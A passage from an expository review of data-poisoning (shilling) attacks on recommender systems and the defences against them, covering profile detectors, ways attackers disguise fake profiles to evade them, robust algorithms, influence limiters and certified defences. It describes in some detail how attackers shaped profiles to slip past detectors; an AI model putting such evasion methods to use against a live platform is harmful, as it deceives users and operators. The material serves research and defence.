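A newer approach is to look at what the items are as well as how people rated them. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a fake profile's random filler items don't make sense together. A person's list of films usually has some pattern, and a language model can look for one in the titles and descriptions.

Their detector first uses a lightweight filter to select profiles that closely resemble another profile or consist mostly of unpopular items. A language model then reads the item descriptions in each selected profile and labels the profile real or fake. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of fake and genuine profiles. They penalized it more for missing a fake profile than for accusing a genuine user. The base-rate calculation suggests the opposite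 weighting wherever an accusation has serious consequences.

They tested it on film ratings, news reading and clothing purchases, against random, bandwagon and four machine-learned attacks. The attack size was 1%, and each fake profile was as long as the average genuine one. The table shows averages over the six attacks. CBS is an older method that spreads suspicion from one profile to others connected to it. The last column applies the precision formula to the published rates.

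| Data | Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | SemanticShield | 100% | 99.93% | 93% |
| Films | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, no extra training | 92.7% | 99.28% | 56% |
| Films | CBS | 95.0% | 98.41% | 37% |
| News | SemanticShield | 99.4% | 99.76% | 81% |
| News | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, no extra training | 86.1% | 99.03% | 47% |
| News | CBS | 86.4% | 98.33% | 34% |
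| Clothing | SemanticShield | 99.7% | 99.49% | 66% |
| Clothing | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, no extra training | 91.6% | 97.71% | 29% |
| Clothing | CBS | 76.9% | 98.23% | 30% |

Three other detectors, including ones that look for groups, had much lower specificity. The worst flagged 44% of genuine news readers on average.

SemanticShield is a large improvement, but its flags are still less reliable when fake accounts are rare. On a clothing site with a million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, it would flag about 5,000 genuine customers at its published rates. If only 1,000 accounts were fake, about 16% of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

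The sensitivity figures are also based on small samples. Nearly all of SemanticShield's published rates are consistent with about 60 fake profiles per attack, and catching 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate as low as 95%. Its sensitivity was between 96.7% and 100% on two attacks that it hadn't trained on. However, none of the attackers were trying to fool a detector that uses titles. Eve could choose filler items that go together, such as twenty romantic comedies. A genuine family sharing one account might also have a list that looks incoherent.

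Li, Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of ordinary recommendations by how often an item that a person really chose appeared in that person's top 50. On the clothing data, the attacks reduced this hit ratio to 95.9% of its original level, and filtering restored it to 99.1%. On the news data, it was 99.7% of the original with or without the filter. These figures don't show how often the target items still reached people's lists after filtering.

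Feng, Yang and colleagues present another recent detector, STOP, in *Is there a bottom line for poisoning?* (2026), which focuses on attacks that closely imitate genuine behaviour. They report that it improves detection by 12.3% on average and reduces false alarms by 2.75% compared with existing methods. They also applied STOP to real data without knowing which profiles were fake. The suspicious profiles had recognizable habits, such as extreme ratings and reviews in contradictory styles.

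Tests like that are uncommon. The survey *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (2026) finds that existing defences rarely deal with real, unlabelled data. Supervised detectors need labelled examples, which researchers nearly always produce by running known attacks on data they assume to be clean. If the data already contain fake profiles, the classifier learns to treat them as genuine. An operator can estimate precision by sending flagged accounts to human investigators, but sensitivity on a live site is much harder to measure because the number of unflagged fake profiles is unknown.

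## Detecting coordinated groups, and how attackers adapted

A profile with 51 ratings gives a detector little evidence. But an attacker usually needs dozens of profiles, all rating the same target item. Williams called this critical mass. One profile that resembles an average attack may be a coincidence, but a thousand that resemble it and also favour the same book probably aren't. Some detectors therefore look for signs that profiles belong together.

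### A shared target

The DePaul classifier had one attribute of this kind, target model focus. Several of its other attributes work by guessing which items in a profile might be the target, and target model focus measures how many profiles lead to the same guess. If guessing method $m$ marks item $i$ as a possible target in $q_{i,m}$ profiles, then

$$\text{TMF}_u=\max_{m,\;i\in T_u}\;\frac{q_{i,m}}{\sum_j q_{j,m}}$$

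where $T_u$ holds every item marked in user $u$'s profile and the sum runs over all items.

Suppose a method marks one film per profile as the suspected target, and Eve mounts a 5% attack by adding 47 fake profiles to MovieLens's 943 genuine ones. If the method guesses right for every fake profile, the target gets 47 of the 990 marks, or 4.7%, while the average film gets 0.06%. But genuine users' marks cluster on popular films such as *Star Wars*, which many people give five stars. In a 1% attack, the target's share is only 0.9% and may not stand out from a popular film's.

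UnRAP, an algorithm that needs no labelled examples, infers the target item and then uses it to find fake profiles. It scores each profile by how far its ratings differ from those predicted by the user's and items' averages. It takes the ten highest-scoring profiles, finds the item they rate most unusually, and treats that as the target. It then collects profiles down the ranking until those remaining no longer lean one way on that item, and drops any collected profiles that haven't rated it or that rate it in the opposite direction.

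Neighbourhood filtering runs only when the system makes a prediction. To predict Alice's rating of a book, the program splits her neighbours into two clusters and compares their average ratings of it. If the averages are far apart, it treats this as an attack and removes the cluster whose ratings vary less, because fake profiles all give the target the same rating. In tests on MovieLens data, at least 75% of the neighbours it kept were genuine, but when the attack was small, many of those it removed were genuine too. The filter can also mistake honest disagreement about a book for an attack. With no attack, it raised the recommender's mean absolute error by about 10%, compared with 0.4% for the DePaul classifier.

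### Bursts of ratings

A profile that gains 100 ratings in a minute almost certainly comes from a script, as Williams points out. An attacker can slow the script down, but can't avoid changing the target item's ratings. Williams therefore tested two detectors that monitor items instead of profiles.

One borrows the control chart, which factories use to notice when a process has gone wrong. The program groups films that have similar numbers of ratings and similar averages. It flags a film if its average rating falls outside

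$$\bar X \pm \frac{3\,\bar S}{\sqrt{n-0.5}}$$

where $\bar X$ is the average rating in the group, $\bar S$ is the typical standard deviation of a film's ratings, and $n$ is the average number of ratings per film. (The formula is an approximation for $n$ of 25 or more.)

The table shows why this works better for some films than for others. The first two columns describe Williams's five groups, and the last two show how a 3% attack (28 fake profiles) would affect a typical film in each group.

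| Genuine ratings | Average rating | Average after 28 fives | Average after 28 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2.61 | 3.74 | 1.85 |
| 32 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 2.34 |
| 87 | 2.68 | 3.24 | 2.27 |
| 98 | 3.54 | 3.87 | 2.97 |
| 246 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.53 |

At an attack size of 3%, the chart caught every push attack on films like those in the top three rows. It often missed small push attacks on the other two groups, whose average ratings were already high and hardly moved. It caught most 3% nuke attacks in every group. The method works best on films with few ratings, which are also the easiest to push.

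The other detector compares an item with its own past. Williams divided seven months of MovieLens ratings into 72 intervals of three days, treated the first 20 as trustworthy, and spread each attack at random over the next 20. The program flags an interval as a possible push attack if the average rating in it satisfies

$$\bar x_t > \mu + z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $n$ are the average, standard deviation and number of the item's ratings in the trusted period, and $z$ sets how strict the test is. A matching lower limit detects nuke attacks. Small push attacks on well-liked films were again hard to see, and nuke attacks on the same films were easy.

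This detector's precision was much lower than the control chart's, possibly because of its formula. With 40 trusted ratings and a standard deviation of one star, the limit at the usual 95% level ($z$ = 1.96) is only 0.31 stars above the average. But a three-day interval may contain a single rating, and one honest four-star rating for a film that averages 3.5 would exceed that limit.

Williams thought false alarms mattered less here, because flagging an item or a time interval doesn't exclude any users. A flag shows the operator which profiles to examine, which saves work on a large site, and the method forces attackers to spread their ratings over a longer period. But it needs a trusted rating history, which new films don't have. Sellers also most want to push new films, and a burst of honest ratings is normal when a film comes out.

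### Profiles that vary together

Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data. Mehta's unsupervised alternative looks for structure in the ratings without labelled examples. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for summarizing many variables by the few patterns that explain most of their variation. Here the variables are the users.

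Fake profiles made by the same recipe tend to have ratings that rise and fall together. The covariance between any two of them may be unremarkable, but 47 profiles form 1,081 pairs, and small covariances add up over that many. The aim is to find the group of profiles with the largest total covariance. Checking every group is impossible, since there are about $10^{81}$ ways to choose 47 profiles from 990. In outline, the method avoids this as follows:

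1. Compute the covariance between every pair of profiles. This gives a table $S$ with a row and a column for each user.
2. Break $S$ down into its eigenvectors $x_i$. Each is a pattern of users who vary together, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the variation it explains.
3. Represent a possible group by a list $y$ that has a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. The group's total covariance is then
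$$y^{\top}Sy=\sum_i (y\cdot x_i)^2\,\lambda_i$$
so it is large if the group lines up with the patterns that have large eigenvalues.
4. Choose the group that has the least in common with the three to five patterns with the smallest eigenvalues.
5. Flag the $r$ profiles in that group, where $r$ is the operator's estimate of how many are fake.

*Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2009) compares this with a second detector, based on probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA). PLSA explains the ratings by a few hidden types of user and clusters people by type. Most fake profiles land in one unusually tight cluster, so the detector removes the tightest cluster.

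Mehta and Nejdl tested both methods on average attacks with an attack size of 10%. The PCA method was very accurate, even when the attack mixed random, average and bandwagon profiles. PLSA's sensitivity never exceeded 80%, because it picked the wrong cluster about one time in five. When that happens, it deletes a whole group of like-minded genuine users and leaves the attack profiles in place. Weaker attacks were harder for PLSA to detect, since their profiles tended to scatter across clusters.

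In these tests, the researchers set $r$ to the number of fake profiles they had added. Sensitivity and precision are then always equal, because each fake profile the detector misses is replaced by a genuine one in the flagged group. An operator doesn't know how many fake profiles there are. A 10% attack on 943 users adds 94 fake profiles. An operator who guessed 47 would catch at most half of them, and one who guessed 188 would have a precision of at most 50%. If there were no attack, every flagged profile would be genuine. Later versions try to avoid the guess, for example by repeating the analysis after adding random noise to the ratings.

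### Disguising a known attack

Williams recognized that attackers adapt to detectors, and tested three disguises against the DePaul classifier. Noise injection adds a small random amount to each filler rating. User shifting raises or lowers all of a profile's filler ratings by the same amount, which varies from profile to profile. Target shifting gives the target four stars instead of five, or two instead of one.

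Target shifting hardly helped the average and random attacks. Williams thought it might help the segment attack more, since the attributes used to detect that attack rely on extreme ratings. The other two disguises were much more successful, especially in short profiles. In a 1% push attack, they lowered the classifier's sensitivity to average-attack profiles by more than 37%, and to random-attack profiles by a similar amount. In nuke attacks, sensitivity fell by more than 30% for the average attack and more than 50% for the random attack.

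With no detector in place, profiles disguised by noise injection or user shifting moved predictions nearly as far as the originals. User shifting adds the same amount to every filler rating, which barely changes how well a profile matches Alice because Pearson correlation subtracts each person's average. It does change the gap between the profile's ratings and the films' averages, which several of the classifier's attributes measure. A profile shifted upwards pulls the target up a little less and one shifted downwards a little more, so these differences nearly cancel out over many profiles.

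With the classifier on, user shifting was the most effective version of both push attacks. Noise injection also made the average attack more effective, but it slightly weakened the random attack, which is already noisy. The noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 stars, so the difference it made suggests the classifier had learned fine details of the simulated attacks it was trained on.

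Correcting for small overlaps limited the disguised attacks more than detection did. With the correction and the classifier together, Williams measured a maximum prediction shift of 0.06, a maximum that includes the disguised attacks.

### Diverse profiles and popular filler

PCA doesn't depend on a known attack model, so these disguises threaten it less, but it does assume that fake profiles resemble one another. Neil Hurley and colleagues challenged this assumption in two papers at the 2009 ACM RecSys conference.

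Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, studied recommenders that sort users into clusters and predict ratings from the cluster averages. These had seemed robust, but Cheng and Hurley argued that nobody had yet designed an attack for them. Ordinary fake profiles are so alike that they tend to fall into the same cluster and influence few users outside it, so Cheng and Hurley made theirs differ from one another. On MovieLens, with an attack size of 5%, the diverse attack increased the number of predictions of four stars or more by 40%, compared with about 10% for an ordinary average attack. The low similarity between its profiles also made it easy to hide from PCA-based detection.

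Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, treated detection as a statistical test. They built one model of how genuine users rate and another of how attackers do, and asked which explains a profile better. The usual way to compare them is the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{profile}\mid\text{attack})}{\Pr(\text{profile}\mid\text{genuine})}$$

A large value suggests an attack. The test can use which items were rated as well as the ratings themselves, and in standard attacks the choice of items reveals a lot.

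Suppose Eve's profiles rate a random 3% of the films. A film that seven of the 943 genuine users have rated appears in 0.74% of genuine profiles but 3% of hers, so finding it in a profile multiplies $\Lambda$ by about four. If the choices are independent, ten such films multiply it by about a million. $\Lambda$ also nearly doubles when a profile lacks a film that half of the genuine users have rated, because 97% of Eve's profiles lack it and only 50% of genuine ones do.

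Hurley and colleagues found that this kind of test readily detects the standard attacks, but attackers can also use it to work out what to change. In their "average over popular" attack, the filler ratings still follow the films' averages, but the filler items come only from the most popular films, which removes the obscure films that make random filler conspicuous. They showed that effective attacks could evade every detector proposed up to then, including PCA, which had worked very well against standard attacks. They then redesigned the statistical detector, and it caught the new attacks too.

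One question left open is whether a fake profile could be statistically identical to a genuine one and still work. O'Mahony's sampling attack comes close, since it copies genuine profiles and adds only a rating for the target. A test that examines profiles one at a time would have almost nothing to detect except that rating, but an operator could search for copies.

### Learned profiles

Machine-learned attacks automate this search for realistic profiles. Lin and colleagues argued that earlier attacks were easy to detect because their profiles had no personal habits. They reported that their own attack, Leg-UP, was "virtually undetectable" by a leading detector. Plots showed that its profiles were distributed much like genuine ones and varied as much, and this variety defeats methods like PCA.

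Detectors have improved since then. SemanticShield, the detector that reads item titles, caught nearly every fake profile in its 2025 tests against six attacks, four of them machine-learned.

Lin and colleagues tested their attack on detectors that existed when they designed it, and SemanticShield's developers tested their detector on attacks that existed when they trained it. The newer method succeeded in both cases, so these results don't show that detectors are now ahead.

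A detector that looks for coordination needs at least two profiles, so it would miss Huang and Li's attack with a single fake profile, which was sometimes enough on data sets with only a few ratings per item.

### Does hiding cost the attacker?

The DePaul group had expected that an attacker who avoided the known attack models would have to use weaker profiles, and would therefore need a larger, more noticeable attack. Williams would consider a defense successful if it made attacks take more resources than they were worth, even if it didn't catch every one.

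Some evidence suggests that an attack could lose most of its effect when its profiles look normal. O'Mahony's group designed a "popular attack" that gives well-known films one of the two lowest ratings, the higher one for films that people like more, and gives the target the highest. With an attack size of 2% on a user-based system, it put the target on 65% of top-ten lists. An average attack with equally long profiles, also built from popular films, put it on 3%. The average attack's ratings look normal, but the popular attack's filler ratings are three or four stars below its rating for the target, a gap that the DePaul attribute FMTD measures. On MovieLens, Leg-UP's attack was also more effective without the network that makes its profiles look genuine.

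But the argument assumes that the known attacks are close to the strongest possible, and later work has undermined this. Leg-UP usually beat the hand-designed attacks even when disguised, and on the sparse car data the disguise made it stronger. Cheng and Hurley's diverse profiles were both more effective and harder to detect. Even Williams's own disguises barely weakened the attacks, which Williams took as evidence that profile classification needed to be combined with other detectors.

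Whether larger attacks are easier to detect depends on the detector. They are easier to detect with methods that track an item's ratings, such as the control chart, which became more precise as nuke attacks grew. But they were often harder to detect with the DePaul classifier, whose sensitivity to average and random attacks fell as the attacks grew.

Detection forces an attacker to create $1/(1-s)$ fake profiles for each one that survives, where $s$ is the detector's sensitivity. At 70% sensitivity, that is 3.3 profiles. If a disguise lowers sensitivity by 37%, to 44%, the number falls to 1.8. At the 99.4% that SemanticShield achieved on the news data, it would be 167. A good detector could therefore make an attack uneconomic, as Williams hoped, but only until the attacker finds a disguise that works against it. The deterrent depends on the detector's current accuracy, because stealthy profiles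 are not necessarily weak.

Attackers can't disguise the change in the target's ratings. This makes a successful attack on an established film with hundreds of ratings hard to hide from an operator who watches that film. But a few dozen fake ratings are enough to attack a new film that has only seven, and the operator has few earlier ratings to compare them with.

### Data assumed to be clean

Nearly all these figures, like those for single-profile detectors, come from attacks that researchers inserted into data they assumed to be clean. The control chart experiment counted every alarm on an unaltered film as a mistake, and the time-interval experiment relied on the assumption that two months of ratings were genuine.

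If the profiles labeled genuine include an older attack, a detector that flags those profiles is scored as raising false alarms, so its precision looks worse than it is. A supervised detector also learns to accept similar profiles. Unsupervised methods such as PCA avoid this second problem, but a large enough older attack could still lead them to flag it instead of the new one.

The planted attacks are also probably simpler than real ones. In most experiments, one attacker uses one method for one target. Companies have been reluctant to describe the attacks they see, so researchers don't know how closely the simulations resemble real attacks.

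Real data also contain coordination among genuine people, which these experiments leave out. In the autumn of 2008, crowds of players rated the video game *Spore* on Amazon to protest against its copy-protection software. Their ratings arrived in a burst, were similar to one another and distorted the game's recommendations, so a group detector could easily have flagged them. But most of the players were presumably real customers expressing a real opinion, and ratings alone can't show whether a group of accounts belongs to many people or to one person.

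A few researchers have looked for groups in real data. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* describes a PCA-based method that uses behavioural features to rank suspicious groups of users on the Chinese shopping site Amazon.cn. A study like this doesn't assume the data is clean, but nobody can tell how many groups it missed.

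## Limiting influence without identifying the attackers

A detector protects a system only until attackers learn to imitate the profiles it accepts. An operator can instead limit how far any one profile can change recommendations. The operator then doesn't have to decide which profiles are fake, so a customer with odd tastes keeps her account. But the system also makes less use of the information in genuine profiles.

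### Choosing a harder algorithm

Some algorithms already impose such a limit. In item-based filtering, fake profiles can change only the weights on Alice's own ratings, and Lam and Riedl's strongest push attack moved item-based predictions about a third as far as user-based ones. But the segment attack removed much of that advantage for the users Eve most wants to reach, and researchers later designed effective attacks on clustering and matrix factorization too.

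Hybrid systems also use information that fake profiles can't change, such as a film's genre or cast. The DePaul group thought in 2007 that hybrids might resist attacks better. If an item-based system gave equal weight to similarity in ratings and similarity in content, Eve's profiles would shift the overall similarity between her book and Alice's favourite by half as much. The content information would help less if Eve had written a fantasy book and aimed it at fantasy readers, because the content similarity would already be high.

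### Giving outlying ratings less weight

Ordinary matrix factorization minimizes squared errors, so a rating three stars from the prediction counts nine times as much as a rating one star away. This gives Eve's five-star ratings for an unpopular film a lot of influence. Some robust versions reduce that influence by using an error measure that grows more slowly for large errors. Others use least trimmed squares, which ignores the ratings that the model fits worst. Cheng and Hurley (2010) applied this method to recommenders in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*.

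Suppose a film's seven genuine ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their median minimizes the sum of absolute errors, so outliers affect it less than they affect the average, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

| Fake fives added | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.79 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3.87 | 5 |

Three fake ratings don't move the median. But once the fakes outnumber the genuine ratings, the genuine ones become the outliers, and the median does worse than the average. Robust factorization also uses other information, but it has the same difficulty with new and obscure films.

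An early version that used a slower-growing error measure improved accuracy but added little stability. Later results are better. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) tested a robust method of filling in the ratings table against nuke attacks on the smaller MovieLens dataset. With each of three robust error measures, the attacks moved the target's predicted ratings much less than with the neural recommender NeuMF or soft-impute, a standard method without this protection. Larger love/hate attacks moved the robust predictions slightly further, but still much less than those of the other two methods.

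A system can also learn a weight for each rater. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) does this for the programme in which users of the social network X rate one another's fact-checks. The experiment replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 active raters. A third of these corrupted raters voted by ideology, a third at random, and a third always voted "helpful". Honest raters had an average weight of about 1, and corrupted raters averaged between 0.46 and 0.63. If influence is proportional to weight, an attacker would need about twice as many accounts for the same influence. The corrupted raters weren't coordinating, so the experiment doesn't show how the weights respond to a group with one target.

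### Trust scores that fake profiles can inflate

Recommenders can also give more weight to users whose past ratings accurately predicted other users' ratings. O'Donovan and Smyth, in *Is Trust Robust?*, tested whether this protects a system from attack and found that it can make an attack worse.

Their method computes a trust score for each profile $p$ and item $i$. It uses $p$ as the only neighbour to predict the ratings that other people gave the item, and counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a set distance of the real rating. The trust score is the share of correct predictions:

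$$\text{Trust}(p,i)=\frac{\text{correct predictions from } p \text{ for item } i}{\text{all predictions from } p \text{ for item } i}$$

The recommender ignores profiles with low trust. It weights the others by the harmonic mean of trust and similarity, which is high only if both are high.

This method is vulnerable because fake profiles take part in the scoring. Suppose a film has seven genuine ratings and Eve adds 47 fake profiles. If the profiles within each group agree but the two groups disagree, each fake profile correctly predicts 46 of the other 53 ratings and gets a trust score of 87%, while each genuine profile predicts only six and gets 11%. O'Donovan and Smyth call this the reinforcement problem.

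In a test on the smaller MovieLens dataset, average-attack profiles pushed *Toy Story*, which had 452 genuine ratings and so wasn't an easy target. At an attack size of 15%, the prediction shift was 0.8 for the standard user-based system and about twice that for the trust-based system.

They then let only 100 chosen profiles judge the others. When all 100 were known to be genuine, the shift fell to 0.2. But an operator doesn't know which profiles are genuine, and more practical choices worked less well. Picking the 100 judges at random, or for their diversity, gave a shift of about 0.6. Another option was to pick the oldest profiles, which would exclude a sudden wave of new fake ones but not accounts that Eve created a year earlier.

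Without an attack, all the trust-based versions predicted ratings more accurately than the standard system. The version in which everyone judged everyone had 22% less error, and using only 100 judges reduced that improvement.

### Earning influence by predicting well

In Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, published in 2007, accounts can't build influence by vouching for one another. An account gains influence over a user's recommendations only by making predictions for that user more accurate, and only that user's own ratings count as evidence. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami compare the system to a prediction market, where traders gain or lose according to how much they improve the price.

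The limiter works on top of an ordinary recommender, which predicts the probability that Alice will like an item and updates this prediction as each new rating arrives. Each account $j$ has a reputation $R_j$. Let $\tilde q_{j-1}$ be the prediction just before the account rates the item, and $q_j$ the prediction that the recommender would make after counting the rating in full. The limiter moves the prediction only part of the way:

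$$\tilde q_j=(1-\beta_j)\,\tilde q_{j-1}+\beta_j\,q_j,\qquad \beta_j=\min(1,R_j)$$

If Alice later rates the item, the limiter sets $\ell$ to 1 if she liked it and 0 if she didn't, and updates the reputation:

$$R_j\leftarrow R_j+\beta_j\Big[(\ell-\tilde q_{j-1})^2-(\ell-q_j)^2\Big]$$

The bracket is how much the full rating would have reduced the squared error. It is negative if the rating made the prediction worse.

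An account's total net damage can't exceed its starting reputation, for two reasons. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1 here, so an account can never lose more reputation than it has. And moving a prediction a tenth of the way towards a wrong answer does at most a tenth of the damage of moving it all the way, so an account always loses at least as much reputation as the damage it does. If the operator wants $n$ fake accounts to do at most $c$ of damage in total, it gives each account a starting reputation of $c/n$. Resnick and Sami call such a system $(n,c)$-robust.

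Suppose the operator sets $c$ to 1 and $n$ to 100, so every account starts with a reputation of 0.01. Eve uses 100 accounts to push a series of bad books to Alice. Each book starts with a prediction of 0.2, and a single rating from any of Eve's accounts would raise the prediction to 0.9 if the rating counted in full. Alice dislikes each book and rates it before Eve pushes the next.

| Book | Prediction without the limiter | Prediction with the limiter | Added squared error with the limiter |
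|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Without the limiter, each book Eve pushes adds 0.77 to the total damage. With it, her accounts have almost no influence after three books, and the total stays below 0.6 however many more she pushes. But the first book still rises from 0.2 to 0.64, which might be enough to get it onto Alice's list. Resnick and Sami chose to cap the total damage without guaranteeing anything about a single item, because a fixed cap on every item would also limit the influence of people who have proved reliable.

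Eve has few ways round the rule. Copying the consensus gains her no reputation, since a rating that doesn't change the prediction can't improve it. She can build up reputation by rating honestly and use it later, but by then her accounts have helped Alice by at least as much as the reputation they gained. Timing is a bigger problem for the rule as written above. If Eve pushed ten books at once, before Alice had rated any of them, her accounts would have their full starting influence on each, and the damage would be ten times 0.37. To prevent this, an operator would have to divide each account's influence among its ratings of books that Alice hasn't rated yet.

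The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. A fake rating stays in the data and affects later predictions once other ratings arrive, but the method does not count those effects against the account. Resnick and Sami regard this as a serious gap because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out the delayed effects in advance.

### What the limit costs genuine raters

A new genuine rater starts with the same tiny reputation as a fake one. Suppose Bob shares Alice's taste, and each of his ratings would raise the prediction for a book she likes from 0.5 to 0.8. That reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.04, a gain of 0.21, so each rating multiplies his reputation by 1.21. The table shows how long he has to wait if the operator sets $c$ to 1.

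| Fake accounts the system must withstand | Bob's starting reputation | Useful ratings before Bob has full influence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 73 |

Because reputation grows by multiplication, the wait grows with the logarithm of $n/c$. Resnick and Sami proved that the limiter discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ information from each genuine rater. Protecting against 10,000 times as many accounts makes Bob wait about three times as long, which seems a small increase for that much protection.

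But each of those ratings must be for a book that Alice rates afterwards. Two people who each rate 106 of MovieLens's 1,682 films have only about seven in common if they choose at random. Real users share more, since many watch the same popular films, but plenty of genuine raters would never reach full influence over Alice. Resnick and Sami suggest learning about a rater from several recipients at once, but leave open how to do it safely.

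Their 2008 paper showed that any $(n,c)$-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of $\log(n/c)$ from every genuine rater. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random, some of which will look like experts by luck. If an account has an even chance of guessing each of Alice's verdicts, the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024, so an attacker with 1,024 accounts can expect one perfect record. With a million accounts, the attacker can expect one with about 20 correct guesses in a row. The operator therefore can't trust a record that short, even if it is Bob's. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, no record is long enough, and a robust system has to ignore everybody.

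### How a user's own ratings reduce distortion

Yan and Van Roy reached a related bound without keeping a reputation for each account. It applies to what they call linear algorithms, whose predictions are a mixture of the predictions from the genuine data alone and those from the fake data alone. If a fraction $r$ of the profiles are fake, the mixture starts with weight $r$ on the fake part. Each rating Alice enters then shifts weight towards the part that predicted it better. Suppose half the profiles are fake, and the genuine part gives each of Alice's ratings twice the probability that the fake part does. After ten ratings, the weight on the fake part falls from one half to 1 in 1,025.

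For a user who has rated $n$ items, they proved that

$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The proof uses the fact that the mixture always gives Alice's ratings at least $1-r$ times the probability that the genuine data would. Her total distortion is therefore at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$, so the bound on the average shrinks as she rates more.

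Suppose a system is right 80% of the time when it predicts whether people will like an item. If 10% of the ratings are fake, it can stay at 75% or better by making new users rate about 21 items before it recommends anything. If half are fake, the formula gives about 139 items.

Nearest-neighbour filtering has no such protection. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, every genuine profile has a fake counterpart that copies its ratings and adds wrong ratings for the products the genuine one left unrated. The fake profiles remain among Alice's neighbours no matter how many ratings she enters, and the prediction for every second product is wrong by a third of the rating scale.

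In their Netflix experiment, the distortion in both probability-based methods stayed below the bound, while the distortion in the nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. For users with long histories, both probability-based methods were also more accurate than the nearest-neighbour algorithm, and one of them, naive Bayes, had the lowest prediction error of the three. None of the three matched Netflix's own system, though the researchers hadn't tuned them to compete with it.

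The bound doesn't stop Eve from promoting a single book. If her profiles match genuine ones on everything except that book, they predict Alice's other ratings well and so keep their weight.

### Recommendations with a certificate

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a given size, however clever, can change the output by more than a stated amount. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, built the first such recommender. It works as follows:

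1. Pick a small random group of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times. The experiments mostly used 100,000 recommenders.
3. Let each recommender vote for items for Alice, and show her the ten with the most votes.
4. From the margins of the vote, calculate how many of those ten must stay on her list if an attacker adds a given number of fake profiles.

A fake profile can affect only the recommenders whose groups include it. With groups of 200 drawn from MovieLens's 943 users, about 79% of the groups would exclude a single fake profile, but only about 9% would exclude all ten profiles in a 1% attack. With groups of 50, about 58% would exclude all ten. Smaller groups therefore withstand larger attacks, but each recommender learns from less data.

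The table gives the share of the ten recommended films that users had actually rated, measured without an attack. The two base algorithms were item-based filtering and Bayesian personalized ranking, which learns to rank items a user has chosen above those the user hasn't.

| Data | Base algorithm | One ordinary recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
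| MovieLens, 943 users | Personalized ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | Personalized ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

So the vote reduced accuracy very little, and in one case improved it. These runs used somewhat larger groups than most of the tests of the guarantee, but Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for other group sizes. The main drawback is having to train so many recommenders. They trained only 1,000 on a data set of ten million ratings, and fewer recommenders mean a weaker guarantee.

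The guaranteed accuracy is lower than these figures and falls as the number of fake profiles rises. It can reach zero when nearly half the users are fake. The guarantee is also pessimistic, because the proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and whose fake profiles may rate every film, which would make the profiles easy to spot.

A more basic limit is that the certificate covers only attacks meant to spoil recommendations in general. If it guarantees that nine of Alice's ten recommendations will survive, Eve needs only the tenth place. She could take it on every user's list without breaking the guarantee. Jia and colleagues leave a limit on the number of users who see a promoted item to future work. (*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a comparable bound for a language model adjusted to users' preferences.)

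Defences without a proven guarantee also give modest protection against strong attacks. One such defence, adversarial training, exposes a model to simulated attacks as it learns. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tested three recent defences on MovieLens data from 6,040 users, against 60 fake profiles computed by Tang and colleagues' method. The best defence reduced the attack's score on top-ten lists by 20% for one recommender and 11% for another. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) found that filtering out suspicious ratings during training worked mostly against random attacks and could make other attacks more successful.

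### Raising the price of an account

Nearly all these guarantees depend on the number of fake accounts, so they are more useful when accounts are hard to get. An operator could ask for a credit card number or wait before giving a new account any influence. Yan and Van Roy think a card check could work in some places, but that it would intrude on privacy and drive people away from a free service such as YouTube. A shop can count only ratings from people who bought the product. O'Donovan and Smyth point out that an author who wanted to promote her own book with fake ratings would then have to buy many copies of it, and perhaps other books to make her profiles convincing.

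The price of an account also affects how much a system has to discard. If Eve has $10,000 and accounts cost one cent each, the influence limiter must allow for a million of them, and Bob needs 73 useful ratings to gain full influence. If accounts cost a dollar each, it must allow for 10,000, and Bob needs 49 ratings.

Prices alone are a weaker deterrent when an attack needs few accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes an item through a second item that serves as a bridge to the target users, so it needs fewer fake profiles than promoting the item directly. The sellers with the strongest motive may also have the items that are cheapest to manipulate. Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer note in *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost* that manipulation appeals most to providers of unpopular, low-quality items.

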